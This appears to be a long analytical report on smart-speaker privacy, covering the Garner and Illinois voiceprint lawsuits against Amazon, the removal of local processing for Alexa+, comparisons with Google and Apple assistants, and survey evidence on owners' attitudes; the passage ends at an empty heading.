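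Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had apparently bought and set up their device himself, and she had said that she was not technically minded and left such things to him. Amazon argued that this gave him permission to accept its terms for her. The judge rejected the argument because her statement could just as reasonably mean that he opened the box and put the device together. Similar couples could therefore get different legal results, depending on who bought the device and how they talked about it afterwards.

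Amazon also cited a sentence in its terms that has the registrant agree on behalf of "all other persons who use Alexa under your account". The judge refused to apply it to the remaining bystanders because their claims relied on wiretap laws, not on rights in Amazon's contract, and because people do not accept a contract just by using an appliance that someone else bought. If Amazon had won, a babysitter who asked an Echo for a song might have been bound by terms that only the parents had seen.

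That left implied consent, which a court can infer from what people know and do. Amazon cited State v. Townsend, a 2002 case in which Washington's Supreme Court held that a man had consented to the recording of his emails and online chats. He knew that email works by storing messages, and the chat software had warned him that recipients could keep what he wrote.

Judge Lasnik accepted this comparison for commands, because Alexa has to record a question to answer it. But people recorded after a false wake are not using any technology to talk to each other, so they have not chosen a form of communication that creates a record. It also did not matter that Amazon's policies were available online, because Tesoriero had never had to read or accept them.

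Amazon made two more arguments about Washington's law, which protects private conversations from devices "designed to record or transmit" them:

- It said that an Echo is not designed to record talk that is not meant for it. The judge replied that the device is designed to record speech, and that recording the wrong speech by accident makes no difference.
- It said that recordings from false wakes are mostly too short or garbled to count as conversations. The judge saw some merit in this, because Washington courts have excluded recordings that are mainly noise. But someone would have to examine each recording to decide.

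This second argument could still defeat many of Tesoriero's claims at trial, since false wakes often last only a few seconds. It also helps explain why bystanders could not sue as a class. A trial covering everyone who lived with an Echo might require jurors to consider a huge number of short clips one by one.

The remaining claims of two other bystanders, Ricky Babani in Florida and Caron Watkins in Maryland, survived partly because the judge found that Amazon had treated those states' laws as the same as Washington's without showing that they were. He did not rule that either state's law forbids false wakes.

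All three can also continue under the federal wiretap law, which covers only intentional interception. Amazon says its false wakes are unintentional. Each one is, but the company sold millions of devices knowing that they would sometimes record people by accident. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether this was intentional. Federal law also allows a recording if one person in the conversation agreed to it beforehand, which might help Amazon if the other person was the registrant. The judge's order did not discuss this.

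The two plaintiffs who had hoped to represent bystanders in California and Pennsylvania could not continue because the judge found that both had registered an Alexa device. One of them was Kaeli Garner, for whom the case is named.

### Consent after going to court

Judge Lasnik held that Amazon had not shown that Tesoriero consented to accidental recordings made before she sued. She had trained Alexa to recognise her voice to help it understand her accent, and had told it how to address her, but this did not prove she knew it might record her conversations with her husband. Whether she knew remains a question for trial.

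The judge himself decided whether the plaintiff had consented to recordings made after she joined the lawsuit in 2021. He held that she had given implied consent, because she kept using the device and living near it after alleging in court that it recorded people by accident. She can therefore pursue her Washington claim only for earlier recordings.

A court can treat people as having accepted the risk of being recorded if they know that a device may record them and keep using it anyway, even if they object. Tesoriero could presumably have stopped using Alexa, muted the device or asked her husband to unplug it. This legal idea of consent is narrower than the ordinary one, since someone who sues a company for recording her has made it clear that she does not want to be recorded.

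That reasoning is fairer to someone who controls the device than to someone who just lives with it. Asking a husband to unplug a speaker he bought may be hard in some homes, and a child or lodger may have even less say. The ruling also does not settle what happens to a person who knows about false wakes but never speaks to the device, because Tesoriero knew about them and did speak to it.

Every news report about false wakes makes it easier for a company to argue in later cases that a bystander knew about them. A bystander in 2026 would probably find it harder to claim ignorance than one in 2018, even if the speaker behaved the same way.

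### Alexa voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get a person's written consent before collecting a biometric identifier, such as a fingerprint or voiceprint. The company must first explain in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep it. People whose rights are violated can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one without proving that they lost any money.

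The Illinois case concerns Voice ID, an Alexa feature that recognises who is speaking. Customers enrol through the Alexa app by reading a few phrases aloud. The screen tells them Alexa will "learn your voice", and they agree to let Amazon create and store a "voice ID". The plaintiffs say none of the screens explicitly mentions a voiceprint or biometric information.

Amazon argued in 2023 that these screens were enough. The judge called it a "close call" but let the case continue, according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users' BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*. Maatman and Zmick concluded in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed* that companies should be as specific as possible when telling people that they collect biometric data. This standard is stricter than the one in Garner, where Amazon could rely on general statements in its terms combined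 with details published elsewhere.

In November 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama certified a class of people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. Amazon had acknowledged that about 1.18 million Alexa users with an Illinois billing address enrolled in Voice ID between October 2017 and June 2023.

The claims were well suited to a class action because, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explained, everyone who enrolled had seen essentially the same disclosures. A court could therefore decide once, for everyone, whether Amazon collected voiceprints and whether it obtained proper consent. In Garner, by contrast, a court would have had to find out what each bystander knew and what each accidental recording contained.

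Amazon had offered its 87% survey as evidence that most customers gave informed consent. The judge said this was an argument about who should win, not about whether the case could go ahead as a class action. Amazon also plans to argue that Voice ID does not create voiceprints in the legal sense. Defendants may argue in the alternative, so Amazon can claim both that it does not collect voiceprints and that most people understood that it did. However, making both arguments does little to suggest that the original wording was clear.

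Stebbins, one of the plaintiffs, testified that he would never have asked Alexa to learn his voice. After hearing a recording of himself saying "Alexa I want to teach you my voice", he admitted that he had said it. The plaintiffs answered that he had only followed Alexa's instructions. The judge thought Stebbins might have a credibility problem but let him represent the class.

Judge Valderrama ruled that Michael Gunderson could not represent the class because he had enrolled in Voice ID in 2022, while he was already suing Amazon over the feature. The judge thought Gunderson had known, or should have known, what he was agreeing to. The reasoning resembles the ruling against Tesoriero, but Valderrama did not decide that Gunderson had consented. Courts have not settled whether a company can use this kind of defence under the Illinois law.

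Much more money is at stake than in the settlements over false wakes. One negligent violation for each of 1.18 million people would come to $1.18 billion, and the plaintiffs allege at least two each. A court can award less, so this figure is closer to an upper limit for one negligent violation each than to a forecast. The limit would be higher if the violations were reckless or intentional. Amazon told the judge that class members had claims worth thousands of dollars, in arguing that they could afford to sue separately.

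In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the class. *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025) reports that the two sides had already tried mediation in February without reaching a deal. They scheduled a second attempt for 29 October and had to report to the judge by 5 November. They had not settled as of 7 October, and news outlets do not seem to have reported any outcome from the second mediation.

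## Generative assistants and the end of local processing, 2025–2026

In March 2025, while defending Alexa's voiceprints in Illinois, Amazon told some Echo owners that they could no longer prevent recordings of their requests from leaving their homes. It was about to release Alexa+, a generative voice assistant that uses a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text) to hold a conversation. The change applied to speakers people already owned, even if they didn't want Alexa+.

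### The setting Amazon removed

Amazon had introduced the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting in 2021, according to SlashGear's *Amazon's New Policy Change Might Make You Throw Out Your Alexa Device*. With it on, the Echo interpreted speech itself and did not send Amazon the audio. A consumer-rights wiki run by Rossmann Group quotes an exception for features that needed the audio, such as calls, messages and announcements. Although the setting kept most voice audio in the house, the content of many requests presumably still left, because the Echo had to fetch forecasts and answers from the internet.

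Only three models had the option, and only for US customers who used them in English. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* lists the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot, but the wiki lists the fourth-generation Echo instead of the Dot.

Amazon reported that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting. That figure probably includes customers whose speakers never had the option, which would make it a poor measure of demand. If one customer in 50 owned a suitable device, for example, 0.03% of all customers would be 1.5% of those who could have turned the setting on. That is still low, but few smart-speaker owners change their privacy settings.

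Amazon emailed users of the setting on 14 March and ended it on 28 March, moving them to "Don't save recordings". Under that option, Amazon receives the audio, deletes it after processing the request and keeps only the transcript. A recording triggered by a false wake would normally have stayed in the house before the change, but Amazon now receives it and may keep a transcript for a month.

If a customer chooses not to save recordings, Amazon deletes every voice ID on the account, so Alexa can no longer tell members of the household apart by voice. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* explained that these users would lose personalised music, shopping and reminders. The Conversation (2025) counted voice ID as a second privacy feature that Amazon had disabled.

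Amazon uses recordings to create and update voiceprints. But software can compare a new voice with a stored voiceprint without keeping the old recordings, so Amazon probably could have offered voice recognition to people who refused to let it store their recordings. Some of them might not have wanted Amazon to keep a voiceprint either, but Amazon could have asked them.

### What Alexa+ remembers and whom it tells

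Amazon built Alexa+ on its own Nova models and others from the AI company Anthropic. In its US launch announcement, Amazon (2026) said that customers talked to Alexa+ more than twice as much as to the original Alexa, sometimes in conversations lasting days. Alexa+ therefore collects more data even if each request reveals no more than before.

Alexa+ also retains more information. If a customer mentions liking Thai food, it may use that later when recommending a restaurant. Customers can ask it to save notes, send it documents and link an email account, from which Amazon stores details such as contacts and upcoming events. Amazon may keep extracted text or a summary of a document even after the customer deletes it.

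Anyone using the household's speakers may be able to access the saved notes. The main worry with the original Alexa was that the registrant could play back what a guest had said, but with Alexa+ a guest may also be able to learn what the registrant told the assistant.

Amazon turns on Follow-Up Mode for Alexa+ customers and acknowledges that, in this mode, Alexa may mistake other talk for a follow-up, for instance when someone asks it a question and then turns to speak to another person in the room. Alexa's usual safeguard against false wakes can't catch this mistake because it checks for a wake word, which a follow-up doesn't contain. On compatible Echo Show devices, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word if the camera detects them facing the screen.

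Alexa+ also gives outside companies more context. When a customer uses a company's skill, Amazon may send the company the request along with relevant information from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa passes on details about snorkelling gear and beaches that the customer had discussed earlier, but not with the service.

Alexa+ may also consult outside services to answer ordinary questions. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), customers who use Alexa direct Amazon to share their requests with those services. The number of companies involved is likely to grow. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* that Amazon released tools in July 2026 that let smart-home brands connect more features to Alexa+.

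In Nissenbaum's terms, the information in the playlist example goes to a new recipient. A customer who discussed snorkelling gear with a shopping assistant might not mind a music service knowing about it, but might object if the conversation had been about an illness. In its terms of use, Amazon advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they don't want it used in these ways. That advice is hard to follow with an assistant that Amazon promotes as "deeply personal".

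Most of the older controls remain. Customers can still mute the microphones, play back and delete recordings, choose automatic deletion, refuse interest-based advertisements and manage how Amazon uses their recordings. With the original Alexa, they could also delete recordings by saying "Delete what I just said", once the account holder had enabled the feature. This does not work with Alexa+, according to Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History*, so they now have to use the app or the website.

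The loss matters most to bystanders, who could speak to the device but usually can't open the account it is registered to. Amazon does warn that Alexa may misinterpret spoken deletion requests, and a control that only appears to work could be worse than having no control.

### How Alexa+ spread

Amazon began offering Alexa+ to some US customers in 2025 through an early-access programme, which tens of millions of people joined. In February 2026 it opened the assistant to everyone in the United States, free with Prime or for $19.99 a month without it. People without Prime can also use a limited text version for free.

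By the end of October 2026, Alexa+ was available in 13 countries. Canada was the first outside the United States, in November 2025, and Mexico, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain, Germany, Austria, France and Brazil followed between January and June 2026. It reached Australia on 6 August, India on 16 September and Japan on 29 October. Amazon (2026) plans to add more than ten countries in 2027.

In most of these countries, Amazon offers a free trial and then includes Alexa+ with Prime. In August, TechRadar's *G'day, Alexa+* reported that the Australian trial would end in November, after which people without Prime would pay AU$29.99 a month. In Japan, Alexa+ will cost ¥3,000 without Prime.

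In January 2026 Amazon began automatically switching some US Prime members' Echos to Alexa+. Vice (2026) reported that the message on their devices began "We have exciting news!" and told them they didn't need to do anything. They could not refuse the upgrade beforehand, but they could return to the old version by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+", according to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*.

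Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, described complaints on Reddit about consent and the new assistant's performance. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* reported that others disliked the new voice, unprompted replies and a sense that Alexa was monitoring them. These complaints do not show how many people objected, but they are a reason not to count every Alexa+ user as someone who chose it, particularly as Amazon says 97% of its devices support the assistant.

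### Google and Apple

Gemini for Home resembles Alexa+ in the ways that matter most here, including follow-up listening and the use of customers' history for training. But Google deletes the history after 18 months by default, while Amazon's customers have to choose a time limit. Google also describes voice recognition and history as separate settings, and does not warn that turning off the history disables voice recognition.

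Apple has gone further towards local processing. In June 2026 it announced Siri AI, a generative assistant that handles some requests on the device and sends others to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. Apple (2026) says that these servers do not store personal data or make it accessible to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can check this. Siri AI also has an app for revisiting past conversations, so these must be stored somewhere, presumably on the customer's devices or in their account.

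| | Alexa+ | Gemini for Home | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it handles requests | Mostly Amazon's servers | Mostly Google's servers | The device or Private Cloud Compute |
| What the company keeps by default | Recordings and transcripts until the customer deletes them | Activity for 18 months, if voice recognition and history are on | No personal data from Private Cloud Compute requests |
| Cost of refusing storage | Loss of voice recognition | Google mentions no loss of voice recognition | Does not arise on Private Cloud Compute |

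Apple's promise is the strongest of these, but it did not initially apply to smart speakers. In June 2026, no HomePod on sale could run Siri AI, according to iThinkDifferent's *tvOS 27 Beta 2 Code Confirms Siri AI Is Coming* (2026). In August, 9to5Mac reported signs in Apple's software that HomePod support was coming. A HomePod running the older Siri falls under Apple's older two-year transcript policy. Apple also withheld Siri AI from iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU, but not from Macs (Apple, 2026).

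Willison (2026) noted that Apple licenses a custom model derived from Google's Gemini and can run it on Private Cloud Compute, so it can use Google's model without sending Google the requests. *Siri AI in iOS 27*, from the less established site GeeksChalk, says that Apple is also extending the system to Google's data centres. If so, customers depend on Apple's technical protections working in buildings that Apple does not own.

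### Whether the assistant needs a server

Amazon said it removed the local option because its new generative features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". This is a good reason for the most demanding requests, because large models need much more memory and computing power than a cheap speaker has. Even Apple, which has designed its phones and computers to run models locally, uses servers for some of the work.

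However, a language model on a server can work from text, so a speaker could turn speech into text itself and send only the words, keeping voices and background sounds in the home. The text would lose tone of voice, and a small speech recogniser is likely to make more mistakes, particularly with unusual accents. The server would also still receive what people ask. But some Echos had been recognising speech locally since 2021, so Amazon already had a version that worked well enough to sell.

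Many requests don't need a large model. Amazon says that Japanese customers used Alexa for more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions and about 410 million questions in the year before Alexa+ arrived in Japan. Some of these actions may have been automatic routines rather than spoken requests, but tasks such as switching on a light are evidently a large part of what people want from Alexa.

Some Echos can still operate compatible lights, plugs and switches by voice when the internet connection fails, using a feature called Local Voice Control. When the connection returns, the Echo sends Amazon the recording, even though it has already carried out the request and Amazon doesn't need the recording to answer it.

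A company can process requests on a server without keeping them. Apple says Private Cloud Compute stores no personal data, and Amazon deletes audio after processing it if customers choose not to save recordings. Amazon's need for computing power therefore doesn't explain why it keeps recordings by default.

The cost of maintaining the option is a more convincing explanation. Amazon would have had to maintain a separate way of handling speech on three ageing models for very few people. Its statement that it was concentrating on the privacy tools "that our customers use most" supports this. Cost is a reasonable business reason to drop the option, but it does not mean that the technology left Amazon no choice, especially for customers who wanted to stay with the original Alexa.

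Local processing may also return for reasons other than privacy. ChannelNews' *Amazon Unveils New Premium Alexa+ Devices Amid Privacy Concerns* reported that Amazon planned chips that would let new devices handle some AI tasks themselves. Such chips can make a speaker answer faster, but they protect privacy only if Amazon lets customers keep the audio at home.

### Changing the terms after the sale

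Critics objected that Amazon had changed a product people had already paid for. Scharon Harding of the technology site Ars Technica, quoted in *Alexa Removing “Do Not Send Voice Recordings” Feature*, wrote that customers would have to make privacy concessions to avoid losing functions on "already-purchased devices". Daniel Angus, an Australian professor who studies automated decision-making, called the move "diabolical" in the ADM+S Centre's *Amazon’s new Alexa policy sparks privacy concerns* (2025). He said it breaks "fundamental trust" and called for stronger privacy law.

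Some critics were wrong about what had changed. beSpacific's *Amazon annihilates Alexa privacy settings, turns on continuous, nonconsensual audio uploading* was wrong about continuous uploading, because Echos still sent audio only after detecting the wake word. The ADM+S Centre suggested that Australian owners might have noticed a difference, but the local option had never been available in Australia. Nearly all Echo owners had been sending their requests to Amazon since they first used the speaker.

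Amazon replied that its commitment to customers' privacy was "not changing", that customers could still choose not to save recordings, and that it would learn from their feedback. This answered people who feared they had lost all control, but not those who had chosen to keep their audio at home. For them, Amazon had replaced a setting that stopped it from receiving recordings with a promise to delete them. They had some reason to consider that promise a poor substitute after the government's 2023 case over failed deletions.

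It is unknown how many of them bought an Echo because of the setting. No one who bought one before 2021 could have, and most later buyers had probably never heard of it. The objection is therefore stronger on principle than as evidence of harm, since a company that can withdraw a little-used privacy setting can also withdraw a popular one.

Amazon's terms allow this. Under the May 2026 version, Amazon can change or discontinue any part of Alexa without notice and amend the agreement by posting a new one on its website. Customers accept the new terms by continuing to use Alexa. Some people who had refused a smart speaker were reasonably accurate in anticipating the problem in 2017, when they told Lau and colleagues that this power was one reason for their distrust.

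Customers whom Amazon switched to Alexa+ automatically may also not get all their old settings back when they leave. Amazon says that Follow-Up Mode, which lets a speaker listen for follow-up requests without the wake word, stays on after someone leaves Alexa+ unless they turn it off. If Amazon treats an automatic upgrade as joining, this could apply even to an owner who never asked for Alexa+ and left it the same day.

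## How attitudes have moved since 2020

Smart-speaker ownership in the United States rose from 27% in 2020 to 39% in 2026. But in the best available survey, the share of American owners who said the speakers' constant listening bothered them also rose between 2017 and 2022.

Greater use of smart speakers, less concern about privacy and fewer objections are separate things. Surveys measure use and concern, but nobody seems to have counted objections consistently. Fewer objections could mean that people are content, or that they no longer expect objecting to work.

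### Ownership and use

Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026) gives the longest American series. For the United Kingdom, the communications regulator Ofcom uses figures from RAJAR, which measures radio audiences, in its *Media Nations 2026 UK Report* (2026).

| Year | US, people aged 12 and over | UK, people aged 15 and over (12 months to March) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 27% | no figure |
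| 2021 | 33% | no figure |
| 2022 | 35% | 38.3% |
| 2023 | 36% | 46.1% |
| 2024 | 34% | 46.5% |
| 2025 | 35% | 49.0% |
| 2026 | 39% | 49.3% |

Smart-speaker ownership in the United States stayed at about 35% from 2022 to 2025. The rise in 2026 may be real, but Edison Research surveyed only 2,050 people and drew half of them from a panel not recruited at random. Edison ran the survey in January, before Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the country, so the general release cannot explain the rise.

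In 2026, 35% of American adults told Pew Research Center they had a smart speaker (*Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker*, 2026). That is ten points more than in Pew's 2019 survey, but the same as Edison's figure for adults in 2022. The two Pew figures are not strictly comparable, because in 2026 Pew asked about speakers as one of several home devices that use AI.

Other surveys give different figures because they count different things:

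- The research firm Parks Associates found a smart speaker or smart display in half of US internet households, as Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reported. One owner is enough to count a whole household.
- Ofcom's own survey put the share of UK households with a speaker at 22% in 2020 and 39% in early 2022, according to Ofcom's *It won't be lonely this Christmas for smart speaker users* (2022). Ofcom's *Technology Tracker 2026* (2026) switched entirely to face-to-face interviews, so its results do not simply extend that series.
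- A British version of Edison's survey found that ownership among people aged 16 and over rose from 25% in 2021 to 45% in 2025, according to Podcasting Today's *UK consumers embrace smart devices as podcast listening hits new high*.
- In the EU, 16% of people used a virtual assistant in the form of a smart speaker in 2024, Euronews (2025) reported.

People also use their speakers more. In Britain, smart speakers accounted for 9.9% of radio listening in early 2022 and 18.8% in early 2026. Ownership grew by less than a third in that time, so the average owner must have listened more. In a 2022 American survey, 44% of owners said they used their speaker more than in their first month with it, and 21% said less.

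TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecast that smart-speaker shipments would fall by 6% in 2026 because of weak demand, slow innovation and people keeping their old speakers for longer. The number of people using the devices might not fall, however.

### Concern among owners

National Public Media's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2022* (2022) provides the most useful comparison over time, as it repeated several questions from a spring 2017 survey. It surveyed 1,190 American owners online between 28 February and 18 April 2022.

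| Statement | Owners who agreed, 2017 | Owners who agreed, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| It bothers you that your smart speaker is always listening | 38% | 47% |
| You worry that hackers could use it to reach your home or personal information | 48% | 52% |
| You worry that it could let the government listen to your private conversations | 48% | 43% |
| You trust the companies that make it to keep your information secure | not asked | 58% |

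The nine-point rise in the first row is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain much of the smaller changes in the next two rows. NPR and Edison, which produced the report, had an interest in presenting smart speakers as popular, so this unflattering result is easier to believe.

The wording is less satisfactory because it assumes the speaker is "always listening" without saying whether this means checking for the wake word or recording everything. Some people who agreed may have been bothered by constant recording, which the device does not do.

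Because ownership grew so much, the number of uneasy owners grew far more than their share of all owners. In early 2017, about 7% of American adults owned a smart speaker and 38% of those owners were uneasy about its listening, which is under 3% of all adults. In 2022, 35% of adults owned one and 47% of owners were uneasy, or about 16% of all adults.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from two 2019 surveys. The 54% that Pew Research Center found measured concern about data collection, not about being listened to. The other survey, cited by The Conversation, found that 52% of consumers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany worried about passive listening, but it was not limited to smart-speaker owners.

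No later survey seems to have repeated the 2017 and 2022 questions, so there is no trend figure for the period since generative assistants arrived. The nearest recent evidence is about AI in general. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to make it more secure. Speaker owners who held that view could have been thinking mainly of chatbots.

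Young people who grew up with voice assistants may still worry about them. In the focus groups described in *Convenience vs. Control* (2026), participants valued the convenience but worried that devices listened when nobody had activated them. Some had seen advertisements related to what they had said and concluded that companies were sharing their conversations. "I worry about what happens to the recording of your voice," one participant said.

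### Why people still do without one

In 2022, 51% of Americans without a smart speaker told National Public Media that the constant listening was a reason they didn't own one, and 50% cited hackers. By contrast, when Ofcom interviewed 15 people without a speaker that year for *Smart speakers research with the public* (2022), most saw no need for one or thought of it as a luxury. A few worried about being listened to, but mostly as a secondary reason.

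Lack of need is also the most common reason in official European surveys, though these cover all connected devices, including televisions and watches. The table compares the American figures with those from Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) and an undated table from INE, Spain's statistics office.

| Source | Group | No need | Privacy or listening | Hacking or security |
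|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Public Media, 2022 | 1,144 US adults without a smart speaker | no figure | 51% | 50% |
| Eurostat, 2024 | EU residents aged 16–74 who had never used a connected device | 41% | 8% | 7% |
| INE, undated | Spanish internet users, with or without a device | 34.3% | 22.6% | 21.9% |

These surveys measured privacy worries differently, so they do not show that Americans are six times as worried about privacy as Europeans. The American survey asked specifically about speakers and suggested particular worries, which people could easily agree were reasons. The Spanish percentages seem to be shares of all internet users, 54.6% of whom had no connected device. If only people without a device gave reasons, about 41% of them mentioned privacy.

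Eurostat's figures do not form a single series. The privacy reason in its *Internet Of Things* data is labelled "until 2022", so the 8% from 2024 cannot show that concern has fallen since then.

Ofcom sent the 15 non-users in its study a free smart speaker to try for a week, and nearly all of them liked it. This suggests that many people without a speaker are not opposed to having one. But Ofcom left out people who firmly rejected smart speakers, so the study provides little evidence about them and probably understates privacy as a reason for not owning one.

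The share of American non-owners who said they were "not at all likely" to buy a smart speaker within six months rose from 46% in 2017 to 62% in 2022. Individuals did not necessarily change their minds. Media Confidential's *Smart Speaker Users Still Have Privacy Concerns* (2022) pointed out that some of the interested non-owners of 2017 had probably bought one by 2022.

### Unplugging, muting and avoiding in Saudi homes

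Most early research on what people do about these worries came from the United States. For *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 smart-speaker users, 13 of them men, in Riyadh and Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Over about a week, participants marked their speakers and any privacy problems on maps of their homes, kept diaries, and wrote down how they would react to scenarios such as a speaker waking during a private conversation. The researchers interviewed them by video in August and September 2024.

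Many participants muted or unplugged the speaker at sensitive moments, and some avoided discussing private matters near it. One woman said she "didn't trust the mute button" and pulled the plug instead. Another participant believed that recommendations on the family's phones had followed their conversations "many times", so the family now turned the assistant off to talk privately. About half the participants had checked their history or changed settings. The others didn't know how or found the settings frustrating.

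The Saudi participants were far more cautious than the people Lau and colleagues interviewed in Michigan in 2017. This may reflect Saudi norms about modesty, guests and family reputation, which the Saudi study's researchers emphasise, but the methods also differed. The Michigan interviewers let people raise privacy themselves, whereas the Saudi participants spent a week considering things that might go wrong. Some of their answers also described what they would do rather than what they had done. The Saudi study had 16 participants and there is no earlier Saudi study to compare it with, so its results do not show that behaviour has changed over time.

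The Michigan users mostly kept their speakers in busy rooms, but several Saudi participants kept theirs in a bedroom, partly so that visitors could not use the speaker and its microphone could not pick them up. However, this puts the microphone in what may be the most private room in the house.

Keeping a speaker in a private room can also hide it from bystanders. One 19-year-old kept his Echo in his room "because of the privacy" and said the family he lived with did not know about it, so they had no chance to object or to avoid being recorded when they came in. Another participant recalled a female visitor who was uncomfortable near a device with a camera. The repeated American questions about concern went only to owners, so the results leave out relatives and visitors like these.

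In 2022 Ofcom ran a three-week online forum with 100 British smart-speaker users, most of whom did little to reduce privacy risks. Those who did were more likely to turn the speaker off or hold private conversations elsewhere than to change its privacy settings, which some found hard to find. Early in the pandemic, the law firm Mishcon de Reya had told staff working from home to mute or switch off their speakers when discussing clients, The Conversation reported.

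### The privacy paradox

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" when people say they care about privacy but act as though they don't. Speaker owners look like a good example, since nearly half of those surveyed in 2022 were bothered by the listening but had a speaker anyway.

One criticism of the term is that it compares a general attitude with a specific act. *Privacy Perceptions and Behaviors of Google Personal Account Holders in Saudi Arabia* (2023) uses Nissenbaum's theory in this way to explain why the owners surveyed by Malkin and colleagues reported few general concerns but more about children's voices and advertising.

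Critics also say that people often can't reject only some of what a device does. Unplugging a speaker stops the unwanted recordings, but also the music and timers. In *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave people a more precise option. In 35 homes, a program called IoT Inspector showed participants how often their smart devices sent data, and to which internet addresses and countries. Participants could then mark the connections they would like to block. In a separate experiment, 132 people saw simulated reports with different amounts of advertising traffic.

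In both studies, people who found that their devices handled data as they expected were more satisfied, and more satisfied people were more inclined to keep using the device. Willingness to block connections depended mainly on concern about data collection in the experiment, but was linked to satisfaction in the homes. At least in the experiment, then, the decision to keep a device was partly separate from the wish to stop some of what it sent.

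The researchers asked people what they would do but did not track what they later did. They also studied devices other than speakers, and the 35 people in the field study had signed up to use a network-monitoring tool, so they were probably more curious about their devices than most owners. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat continued use of a device as approval of everything it does.

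The Saudi study uses "privacy paradox" more loosely. One participant first said "I don't mind" and later admitted to worrying about passwords and leaks. These two statements contradict each other, but that may only mean the participant had thought about it longer by the second one. Many of the other participants acted on their worries, so the term fits them poorly.

These criticisms resolve much, but not all, of the paradox. Muting a speaker during a private conversation is easy and has little downside, yet many owners who dislike the device listening don't do it. There are five common explanations, and each predicts different survey results.

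### Did people get used to it?

If people accept smart speakers because they get used to them, individual owners should become less concerned the longer they have one. Nobody seems to have tested this by surveying the same owners over several years. The 2017 and 2022 surveys covered different groups, and concern about listening was higher in 2022.

Some of the Saudi participants who still took precautions had owned a speaker for several years. One who had used Alexa for five years pressed the mute button whenever it activated unexpectedly. These cases are some evidence against the possibility that long-standing owners relaxed while newer ones brought the average up.

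There is better evidence of habituation in people's behaviour. Owners use their speakers more than they did at first, and most of Ofcom's participants did not think about the risks from day to day. It seems that people have got used to having the speaker around but still mind the listening when asked about it.

### Did the worried stay away?

The least worried people may have bought speakers first, while the most worried never bought one. If so, concern among owners would rise as sales reached more hesitant buyers, even if nobody changed their mind. Concern among owners did rise, and a rough calculation shows that this selection effect alone could account for the increase.

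The owners of early 2017 would have made up about a fifth of owners in 2022 if they had all kept their speakers. Suppose 38% of them were still bothered by the listening. The share of newer owners who were bothered, x, would then have to satisfy:

0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × x = 47%

This gives x of about 49%. Newer owners would only have to be moderately more worried than the first ones, which is plausible.

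There is also direct evidence that worry keeps some people from buying. In a 2019 survey, non-owners who were interested in a smart speaker gave hackers and constant listening as their two main reasons for not having one, according to MusicRow's *NPR and Edison Research Release Spring Smart Audio Report* (2019).

Worried people's reluctance to buy speakers probably explains why the most determined opponents are missing from surveys of owners, but not why nearly half of owners are bothered by the listening. Some people never chose to buy a speaker. About a quarter of the users in Ofcom's forum had received theirs as a gift or free with something else, and The Conversation reported that more than half of British users said they had one because it was a gift.

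### Did people weigh privacy against convenience?

People make a considered trade only if they know roughly what they are giving up and decide that the benefits are worth it. The benefits are clear enough. In the 2022 American survey, 86% of owners agreed that smart speakers made life more convenient. One disabled man in Ofcom's study had an excellent reason to accept some loss of privacy, because being able to switch on the lights by voice was "the difference between maintaining independence" and having to call his carers.

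Most people in the study had decided more casually. Many bought a speaker out of curiosity or because it was cheap, and knew little about what it could do beyond playing music. This fits the Michigan interviews of 2017, in which few people had weighed the risks. The experiments by Khatun and colleagues also suggest that people judge a device differently once they see where its data goes, so they probably hadn't taken this into account before.

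People may still trade privacy for convenience after buying a speaker. Most of Ofcom's participants thought the benefits outweighed their concerns once they had lived with one. By then they knew the benefits from daily use but could see little of how the company handled their recordings. Convenience therefore explains well why people keep their speakers, but the evidence that they made an informed trade is weak.

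### Did better controls win people's trust?

Apple, Google and Amazon all added privacy controls in 2019. If these reassured people, trust should have risen, concern should have fallen, and owners should know about the controls and use them. In 2022, 58% of American owners trusted manufacturers, but the 2017 survey has no comparable figure, so there is no way to tell whether trust had grown.

The other predictions fit the evidence poorly. More owners were bothered by their speakers listening in 2022 than in 2017, few of Ofcom's participants had changed their settings, and some Saudi users did not believe the mute button worked. These surveys do not show whether concern would have risen further without the new controls.

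Seeing what a company has stored can reassure some people. *Privacy Perceptions and Behaviors of Google Personal Account Holders in Saudi Arabia* cites an earlier study by Farke and colleagues in which the share of participants with privacy concerns fell from 52% to 47% after they looked at Google's record of their activity. The drop was small, and the study covered Google accounts in general, not smart speakers specifically. Trust in improved controls has the least support of the five explanations.

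### Have people given up?

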